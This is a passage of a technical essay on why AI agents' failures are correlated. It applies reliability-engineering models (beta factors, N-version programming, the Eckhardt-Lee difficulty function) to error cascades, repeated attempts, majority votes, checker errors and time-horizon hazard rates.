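Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from step to step, but wrong steps would also follow each other if some runs were error-prone throughout. Suppose that a shared cause affects 19% of the terminal runs and makes each of their steps wrong 58% of the time, independently, while the other runs contain no mistakes. In the binomial failure rate model, such a cause is a nonlethal shock. Wrong steps then occur only in affected runs, so the step after a wrong one is also wrong 58% of the time, even though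 no step influences another. The step after a right one is wrong 5.1% of the time, almost exactly the recorded figure.

A pure cascade and a pure shared cause can thus produce the same step-to-step rates, but they predict different numbers of clean runs (runs with no wrong steps). Rahman and colleagues report enough about their labelled data to make the comparison. Annotators marked 10.9% of steps wrong in the terminal runs, which averaged 31 steps, and 4.3% in the software runs, which averaged 30.

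| Share of runs without a wrong step | Terminal | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, using the marginal error rate | 3% | 26% |
| Cascade: only the previous step matters | 18% | 40% |
| Shared cause: a few bad runs contain all the errors | 81% | 89% |
| Recorded | 55% | 54% |

The product rule is badly wrong for the terminal runs, in the direction that positive dependence predicts. The recorded shares lie between the two extreme explanations. The first two rows assume that every run has the average length. Short runs are more often clean, so accounting for them would raise the figures in both rows, though probably not to the recorded level.

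The persistence of errors shows that steps are strongly dependent, but it doesn't show why. A mixture of cascades and shared causes would fit the runs, but so would cascades alone, if one error can keep causing trouble for many steps. Differences in difficulty could also explain the persistence, because the data combine easy and hard tasks and strong and weak models.

Experiments that insert errors deliberately provide better evidence of cascades. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one by Sinha and colleagues, who gave models the necessary knowledge and a plan, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models' accuracy on later steps fell. Because the experimenters introduced the errors themselves, neither a misread goal nor a hard task can explain the drop. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite a study that compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task and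 found that after one unusual tool call, the chance of another rose by 22.7 percentage points. Differences between tasks can't explain this rise, but a misreading that occurs in only some of the runs could still contribute to it.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to separate causes from consequences directly. An AI judge read each run and labelled each of 6,967 mistakes as a root fault (a new error) or a downstream error, caused by an earlier one. Weighting the figures for each type of mistake gives about 45% root faults and 55% downstream errors. The share of root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last.

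Reasoning mistakes were root faults 69% of the time, compared with 35% for faulty actions such as invalid commands. Reasoning and planning mistakes made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. An agent's visible mistakes therefore often result from an earlier wrong belief or plan.

The falling share of root faults is consistent with a cascade, but the labels had no category for a common cause. If an agent misreads a request and then makes ten wrong edits, the judge might label the edits as ten consequences of the misreading or as ten new errors. The codebook included "misread the goal" as a type of reasoning mistake, but two AI judges agreed poorly on such detailed types (0.30 on the agreement scale), so the study gives no dependable frequency for misread goals. The judges agreed moderately well (0.64) on whether a mistake was a root fault.

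### Where faults enter, and how often there are two

For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues had an annotator record the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the final failure. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The wrong answer or breakdown typically became visible after a further 67% of the run.

Several features of the study favour an early figure. It looked for the *earliest* relevant fault. Two-thirds of the 88 runs were also short, typically about nine steps, so the median corresponds to roughly the second step of such a run. Compared with the decisive step that people had previously labelled in each of the 88 runs, the AI annotator chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Nobody has yet checked its other judgements against human annotations.

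In longer tasks, however, Qi and colleagues found that decisive errors often fell in the middle or late part of a run. Their agents first had to question a customer or explore a large body of code, so the important decisions came later. In the failed software runs of Rahman and colleagues, the median first mistake was at step 14 and the median run had 23 steps. For failed terminal runs, the figures were 7 and 24. Their annotators did not count reading alone as a mistake, so a misreading at the start would be recorded only when the agent acted on it.

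A beta factor estimated from wrong steps depends on when the shared cause enters the run. The model assumes that a shared cause spoils the whole run. A cause that enters halfway through spoils only half of the steps but can still make the run fail, so a developer who counts wrong steps would underestimate the number of runs it affects by about half.

In 34 of the 95 runs (36%), the annotator also found a second fault that contributed to the failure independently of the first. In 26 of these, the second fault was another error by the agents. In the other eight, it was a fault in the harness, the software that runs the agents. For example, a content filter stopped the controlling agent, and the harness submitted an answer that no agent had written.

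If the second fault alone was enough to cause failure, preventing the first would not have saved the run. A record that lists one cause per failed run, as the nuclear database does for each event, would therefore overstate the benefit of removing that cause. Rahman and colleagues' data also suggest that a run can have several root faults. If 45% of their 6,967 mistakes were root faults, the runs with any mistake averaged about three root faults each.

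The earlier 20-step example, with 5% of steps wrong, gives a rough comparison. If errors were independent, 41% of failed runs would have at least two separate causes. With a beta factor of 0.5, 24% would, and with a beta factor of 1, none would. In the recorded runs, the share was 36%, or 27% without the harness faults, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which one shared cause explains every failure. These figures can't be used to estimate beta, because the recorded runs had different lengths and error rates, and the annotator may have missed a second fault because of the first.

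Wang, Wen and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent's state to the moment before the fault would have been enough, which helps to separate cascades from persistent causes. A restored agent would probably do better after a chance slip, but it would start with the same fault if that fault lay in the task description or the plan. The annotator judged that restoring the state would have been enough in 35 runs but not in 56 others, where the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop.

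This suggests that persistent causes were more common than isolated slips in these runs. But this is a judgement based on logs, and nobody tested it by restoring the agents and running them again. A faulty plan also doesn't always come from a misread goal, since an agent can understand a task perfectly and still choose a bad way to do it.

The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the original error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but still relied on the same assumption, so the problem returned in another form.

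### Five attempts at the same task

Repeated attempts give clearer evidence of a common cause when each starts afresh, because an error in one cannot affect the next. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 bug-fixing tasks from five Python projects. Every model attempted each task five times, starting from a fresh copy of the code each time. The projects' tests determined whether each patch (the submitted code change) had fixed the bug.

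On most tasks, a model either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five. The table compares how often a model submitted five wrong patches for a task with the number of tasks on which all five attempts would fail if success did not depend on the task.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks with five wrong patches | Expected if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 | 0.3 |
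| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 18.5 |

Successes also clustered on certain tasks. Claude solved 27 tasks in all five attempts, although only about six would be expected if every task were equally hard.

A cascade could have occurred within any of these attempts, but it cannot explain why separate attempts failed together. The cause must be something they shared, such as how the model interpreted the request, a skill the model lacks, the difficulty of the task or a fault in the tests.

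Mehta argues that the usual cause is a repeated misreading, based partly on similarities among the wrong patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's repeatedly wrong patches overlapped by an average of 0.27 within the same task and 0.01 between different tasks. This is weak evidence, because two patches for the same bug tend to change the same lines of code whatever the reasoning behind them.

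A better comparison is with all the patches that a model submitted for the same task, right or wrong. On what appears to be the same measure, the average similarity of all patches was 0.29 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Llama and 0.42 for Gemini. The repeatedly wrong patches were no more alike, at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.39. Only Claude's repeatedly wrong patches were more alike, scoring 0.18 against 0.13 for all its patches. The similarity of the patches is therefore little evidence of a shared misreading.

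The failures in Mehta's main example had a common cause, but it lay at least partly in a mismatch between the request and the tests. The task concerned Astropy, an astronomy library that automatically converted one type of data into another. The accepted fix removed the conversion. Claude and GPT-5 instead interpreted the task as adding a warning about a future change, and all ten of their attempts failed. But the original request, reproduced on Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, proposed adding such a warning first and removing the conversion in a later version. The agents did the first step, while the tests required the second.

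Such mismatches are common in this benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. The rate for Mehta's 50 tasks is probably lower, because the audit covered only difficult problems, but flawed tests could explain why every attempt failed on some of those tasks.

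A common cause can also produce repeated success. OpenAI found that leading models' training data included some of the problems and their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among Mehta's models, could reproduce the code that the Astropy fix removed. Five successes out of five may therefore come from a memorized answer.

On eight of Mehta's tasks, every attempt by all four models failed, which suggests a cause outside any single model. The overlap in failures between models supports this. Llama submitted five wrong patches on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. But on another 16 tasks, only one of the four models submitted five wrong patches. The cause there must involve the model as well as the task, since at least some of the others did better with the same description and tests. Newer models may solve some of the eight unsolved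 tasks, because coding ability has improved quickly. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Mehta asked Claude and GPT-5 to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing any code, which might help if misreadings caused most of the failures. Success hardly changed, going from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. In another experiment, GPT-5 first had to write a small test that failed because of the bug. Its success rate was 44.0%, although the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16.

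These results do not rule out misreading as the cause. An agent that has misunderstood a request will state the misunderstanding and write a test that agrees with it, and in Mehta's experiment nobody compared the statement with what the user wanted. But the prompts would also make no difference if the agent lacked a skill or the benchmark's tests were wrong. An experimenter could distinguish these causes by giving the agent a correct statement of the goal before it starts. If the failures then disappeared, misreading would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the experimenter would have to look at the agent's skills or the tests.

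## Missing skills and inputs that are hard for everyone

Attempts can fail together even if they share no faulty part and nothing goes wrong during any of them. For example, an agent that can't handle time zone conversions will keep failing on a bug that depends on one, however carefully it works. Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write separate versions of each one.

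### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. The case for this method rested on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

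Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. In 1984 the programs ran on a million random inputs, and Knight and Leveson compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

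Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also show that dependence makes chains fail slightly less often and redundant sets fail more often. At least one of the 27 programs failed on 1.65% of inputs, compared with an expected 1.88% if failures were independent. But two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with an expected 0.4 in a million if failures were independent.

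The faults behind the shared failures mostly came from gaps in knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no ambiguity in the specification that would account for them. A shared teacher can't explain them either, since all the common faults in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities.

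Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each program that had it, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. The straight-line fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One possible reason is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Another is that compilers and tests catch one person's unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so shared faults are more likely to survive. The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other software.

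### The difficulty function

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why independently written programs do not fail independently. Their central quantity, now usually called the difficulty function θ(*x*), is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*.

Choose two programs independently and give both the input *x*. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), and since the choices were independent, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In use, however, the input varies too. Write *X* for a random input and E for the average over inputs. Then

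P(both fail) = E[θ(*X*)²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var(θ(*X*)).

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never met and used different tools. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

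Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than 0.5² = 0.25.

Rare failures can also be strongly dependent. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the programs always handle 99% of requests correctly. For the remaining 1%, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the request. On average, one program fails on 0.58% of all requests, and two programs both fail on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

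In the radar experiment, the 13 joint failures per million imply that difficulty had a standard deviation of about 0.35%, five times its mean of 0.07%. A second program was still very useful, because a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average. Littlewood and colleagues add that majority votes among three of the programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, though some sets of three did worse than some single programs. The formula likewise gives an average over all possible pairs, so it can't establish how reliable any particular pair is.

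Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how varying difficulty affects a majority vote. In one hypothetical population, no program fails on 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With this variation in difficulty, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

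### A missing skill as a difficulty of 1

For an AI agent, the input is a task and the randomly chosen program is an attempt at it. If the agent lacks a skill, every task that needs it has a difficulty of 1, because all attempts fail.

Suppose that 20% of the shop's tasks need a skill the agent lacks, and that attempts at the other 80% fail 10% of the time, independently. The mean failure rate is

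0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28,

and the chance that two attempts at the same task both fail is

0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208.

If attempts at the same task failed independently, the probability of two failures in a row would be 0.28 squared, or 0.078. The actual probability is about 0.21, and the difference, 0.13, is the variance in the probability of failure across tasks. After one failed attempt, the chance that the next one fails rises from 28% to 74%, because 71% of failed first attempts are at tasks the agent can't do. After two failures, the chance that the task is one the agent can't do is 96%.

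The beta-factor model gives the same figures for a shared cause that occurs 20% of the time, with a β of 0.71. But the agent will lack the skill on every attempt until somebody gives it a tool, better instructions or more training, whereas a fresh attempt may avoid a misreading.

A task's difficulty also depends on which model attempts it. A task with a difficulty of 1 for one model may be easier for another, as Mehta's bug-fixing results suggest.

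Two attempts per task are enough to estimate the variance, given enough tasks, but not to show whether the agent lacks a skill altogether. Consider an agent that fails 90% of the time on about a quarter of tasks and 7% of the time on the rest. Its mean and variance are the same as before, although no task is impossible for it. The table shows the chance that every attempt at a task fails:

| Attempts | Independent failures | Agent lacks a skill for 20% of tasks | Agent fails 90% of the time on a quarter of tasks |
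|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.000003 | 0.200 | 0.088 |

The last two columns are identical up to two attempts, but by ten attempts one is more than twice the other. A developer who wants to know whether retrying will eventually succeed therefore needs to run the same tasks many times.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

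Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The methods might use different programming languages or different kinds of testing. The same derivation then gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(*X*)] × E[θ_B(*X*)] + Cov(θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*)).

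Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs A and B can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

Two AI models that lack different skills could behave in this way. Let each model lack a skill that 20% of tasks need, and let each fail 10% of the time on the tasks it has the skill for. Both models then fail 28% of the time overall, and the chance that both fail depends on how many tasks need both of the missing skills:

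| Tasks that neither model has the skill for | Both models fail |
|---|---|
| 20% (both lack the same skill) | 0.208 |
| 4% (the two needs are unrelated) | 0.078 |
| None | 0.046 |

Such complementary weaknesses are possible but can't be assumed. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the radar programs. They found a negative one in another experiment, but the case was rather contrived. Also, if programs from method B fail much more often overall than programs from method A, two programs from A may be a better pair than one from each, even though B's failures fall on different inputs.

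AI agents make it easier to repeat the radar experiment on a larger scale. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and finds that sets of programs written by agents are more reliable than single ones on average, which agrees with the older result. But the radar programs showed that average reliability can improve even when the programs often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier research mostly measured whether generated programs were correct and how much they differed. These measures can miss shared failures, because two programs can look very different and still fail on the same inputs.

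### Separating the model from the input

When one model fails at both stages of a task, the input may be hard, or the model may have a weakness that affects both stages. Li separated these explanations in the two-stage pipeline for detecting network intrusions, using three kinds of pairing. One used the same model and the same input for both stages. Another used the same input but different models. The control used the same model but shuffled the inputs, pairing the first-stage result for one input with the second-stage result for another.

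If failures coincide because of the input, the correlation should remain when the model changes and disappear after shuffling. If they coincide because of the model, the correlation should fall when the models differ.

| Correlation between failures at the two stages | Same model | Different models | Shuffled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from connected devices (RT-IoT2022) | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |
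| Denial-of-service attacks (CIC-IDS-2018) | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |

On the traffic from connected devices, changing the model made almost no difference, and shuffling removed the correlation. Li concludes that the correlation came from inputs that were hard at both stages. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the difficulty functions of the two stages had a positive covariance. The other dataset had hardly any correlation.

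For the connected devices, a shared weakness of the model could still account for up to about 30% of the total covariance for same-model pairs. That total was 0.018, and the 95% interval for the difference in covariance between same-model and different-model pairs ran from −0.0057 to 0.0053. Li had also fine-tuned all six models on labelled examples from the same datasets, so some of the traffic's apparent difficulty may come from their shared training examples.

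The test had only two stages, both classification tasks, and used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. An agent that carries its earlier conclusions through a long run has more ways to repeat a weakness than these classifiers did.

Hard inputs limit what a developer can gain by giving agents different components. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI auditors by listing the components an auditor shares with the agent it audits, such as the model, the tools and the hosting. If the list is empty, the formula gives a correlation of zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that this is an assumption, because reviewers with nothing in common still miss the same hard inputs. Replacing the shared components could therefore remove at most the correlation that the model attributes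 to them.

### How a mixture of tasks lowers the hazard rate

Differences in difficulty also change how the risk of failure appears to develop during a run. Suppose again that 20% of tasks need a skill the agent lacks. In a 20-step run at one of these tasks, the missing skill has a 25% chance of causing failure at each step, so almost every run fails before the end. On the other tasks, each step has a 0.5% chance of failure. Overall, about 28% of runs fail, as before.

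The hazard rate is constant within every run, but the average over all surviving runs falls steeply. For 1,000 runs, it develops as follows:

| Step | Runs still going | Share that need the missing skill | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 847 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 780 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 728 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Runs with the problem fail early, so the surviving runs are increasingly ones that never had it, even though no individual run gets safer as it goes on.

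This matters for a debate about how AI agents fail on long tasks. The research organisation METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's data. An agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

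A constant hazard rate also predicts that the 80% time horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, which is the series system with independent steps.

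In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change. The chance of surviving to length *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *s* sets the overall scale and κ the trend. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls with *t* if κ is smaller and rises if it is larger. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

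The result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to revise his view in February 2026. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone would not have convinced him. He found it decisive that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two versions predict these success rates:

| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
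|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one therefore predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The same agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard rate. Neither figure deserves much trust. Ord notes that METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

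### Why a falling hazard rate does not prove a mixture

The falling rate is to be expected if some tasks need skills that an agent lacks. Ord suggested this in a footnote to his original proposal, where he explained that if tasks differ in their hazard per minute, averaging them makes the overall rate seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. He added that METR's human results could be affected in a similar way, because a group of people with different abilities would also show a falling rate.

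But the same curve could arise without any mixture. An agent might become less likely to fail as it works, because it has learned its way around the code or because the riskiest decisions come early. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a time-horizon curve cannot separate changes within a task from differences between tasks, because it compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks and contains no data on how risk changes during a single task. A mixture could even hide a hazard rate that rises within every task, for instance because the agent's notes become harder to use as they grow.

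Measuring task length in human working time is another complication. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the extra minutes would seem to add little risk of failure, simply because the longer tasks are not much harder for the agent.

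Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence because they hold the task fixed. In the missing-skill example, a developer who ran each task 100 times and recorded where each run failed would find a flat hazard rate of 25% on some tasks and 0.5% on others. If the rate instead fell within single tasks, differences between tasks could not explain the fall, but differences between runs might. For example, if the agent misreads an ambiguous complaint in one run out of five, the runs of that task are also a mixture, and their hazard rate will fall as the misread runs drop out.

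## Retries, votes and checkers that share a cause

The beta-factor model also applies to repeated attempts at one task, and it sets a limit on what retries can achieve. Let *p* now be the chance that a whole attempt fails, with *c* = β*p* and *q* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) as in the 20-step calculation. If somebody can always recognise a working version, the task fails only when all *k* attempts do:

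P(all *k* attempts fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ.

Each extra attempt shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the failure probability never falls below *c*.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent fails 40% of the time on the shop's harder tasks, and half of those failures have a shared cause. Then *c* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.25, and three attempts all fail with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or 0.2125. Three independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. With the shared cause, two more attempts would lower the probability only from 0.2125 to 0.201.

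Only causes that would affect every attempt belong in *c*. A misreading that a fresh attempt might avoid belongs in *q*, while Mehta's tasks with five wrong patches out of five are candidates for *c*, whatever the reason for the failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses a similar division. It attributes failure in every run to a gap in the agent's capability. Mixed results mean that the agent can do the task but does it unreliably, and these are the tasks on which its reliability could be improved.

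The formula also assumes a perfect checker. Suppose every attempt at a task is bound to fail, and the checker wrongly passes 20% of bad fixes. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one of three bad fixes 49% of the time, and at least one of ten 89% of the time. Retrying until a fix passes therefore turns failures that the developers would have noticed into wrong fixes that they accept.

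A checker's mistakes on the same task are probably not independent, though. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within groups of eight answers that a small model gave to the same question. The correlation was close to zero when the checker only had to handle formatting, such as units or degree signs, and between 0.38 and 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, intervals or other structured answers. If a checker gave every attempt at a task the same verdict, it would pass a bad fix on 20% of the hopeless tasks, however many attempts the agent made.

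### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. A shared cause of failure brings the two closer together. With *p* = 0.4 and three attempts:

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | At least one attempt succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 21.6% |
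| 0.5 | 78.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

A wide gap is therefore evidence that many failures are not shared. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of tests on AI agents, reports a substantial gap for every model. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. In Mehta's bug-fixing runs, Claude solved 27 of the 50 tasks in all five attempts and at most 43 in one or more attempts. On this evidence, β for repeated attempts is well below 1, and retrying can solve many tasks that fail the first time if someone can tell which attempt worked.

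An agent that fails the same way every time is consistent, so consistency alone is not a sign of quality. Princeton researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

### Majority votes

When nobody can recognise a working version, developers often take the majority answer. The table gives the probability of failure for both arrangements, again with *p* = 0.4, and counts a vote as lost when most of the attempts are wrong:

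| Attempts | One success is enough, independent | One success is enough, β = 0.5 | Majority vote, independent | Majority vote, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.352 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.201 | 0.317 | 0.283 |
| 15 | 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.214 |

With fewer than 15 voters, the vote does slightly better when half of the failures have a shared cause. The table keeps the overall failure rate at 40%, so each attempt fails only 25% of the time on tasks that the shared cause doesn't affect. A majority vote corrects errors much more effectively when each voter is wrong 25% of the time than when each is wrong 40% of the time. Beyond 15 voters, the independent vote keeps improving, while the vote with a shared cause can't get its failure rate below 0.2.

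With more reliable voters, the shared cause does harm from the start. If each voter fails 5% of the time and β is again 0.5, a vote of three fails 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% if failures are independent. These figures also assume that the votes are counted correctly, and Tunctürk and colleagues showed how quickly an unreliable voting step removes the benefit.

### How many independent voters a panel is worth

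A common way to describe a panel is by its effective number of independent voters. The formula comes from survey sampling, and Ghanem and Al-Bander derive it by comparing variances. Give each of *n* voters a score of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For independent voters the bracket is 1. A correlated panel therefore has the same variance as a smaller independent one with

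*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

members. As *n* grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent voters.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten AI judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 for nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6. Five of the nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's effective votes. Panels of human annotators had about twice as many effective votes, between 4.0 and 5.8.

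Adding poorly chosen judges can make a panel worth less. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), an exploratory search found panels of 16 or 24 models that scored higher than the full panel of 32.

The effective number helps readers judge how much to trust a panel's average. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

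The equivalent number of independent voters is a poor guide to how often a vote fails. In the table's example, the correlation between attempts, *ρ*, is 0.375, so no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 2.7 independent voters. This overstates the failure rate, because three independent voters would fail 35% of the time, while a very large vote fails only 20% of the time. For the voters who fail 5% of the time, the limit is 2.1 independent voters, which understates the failure rate. Three independent voters would fail just 0.7% of the time, while a very large vote fails 2.5% of the time. Predicting how often a vote fails requires knowing how often most of the voters are wrong together, but *ρ* describes only pairs.

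### Two agents that fail on the same tasks

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published an experiment that varied what two agents had in common. It covered 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and scored the results with fixed rules rather than an AI judge. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two copies failed equally often, then when one failed, there was about a 95% chance that the other failed too.

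Replacing one of the copies with a different model significantly weakened the association, and the same happened in two other arrangements of agents. Choosing the replacement from another vendor brought no further significant improvement, although the researchers had predicted one. Every condition also contained a pair that always used the same model, and none of the 15 comparisons of that pair showed a difference. This makes it less likely that something other than the substitution caused the change.

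The 90% may include cascades as well as common causes, because the second agent received the first one's work.

### Why some measures of overlap mislead

Swapping in another model usually changes the failure rate too, and several popular measures of dependence react to that change. Bhardwaj and colleagues name three, including the share of failures that coincide and the ordinary correlation coefficient. To see the problem, compare two invented pairs of agents on 1,000 tasks each:

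| | Equal failure rates | Unequal failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 100 | 100 |
| Second agent fails | 100 | 400 |
| Both fail | 40 | 88 |
| Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | 25% | 21% |
| Correlation | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| Odds ratio | 9.3 | 13.8 |

When the first agent in the unequal pair fails, the second fails 88% of the time, compared with 40% in the equal pair. Yet the unequal pair looks slightly less dependent by the share and the correlation. The share can't be high when the failure rates differ this much. Even if all 100 of the first agent's failures coincided with failures of the second, only 25% of the failed tasks would be shared.

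The odds ratio avoids this limit. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. For the two copies of Mistral Small it was about 780. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' data, the other measures reversed the order of two conditions, and the reversal appeared again on two other systems for running the models. But a developer choosing a spare mostly needs the count of joint failures, which is 40 for one pair and 88 for the other.

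### Does a different model help?

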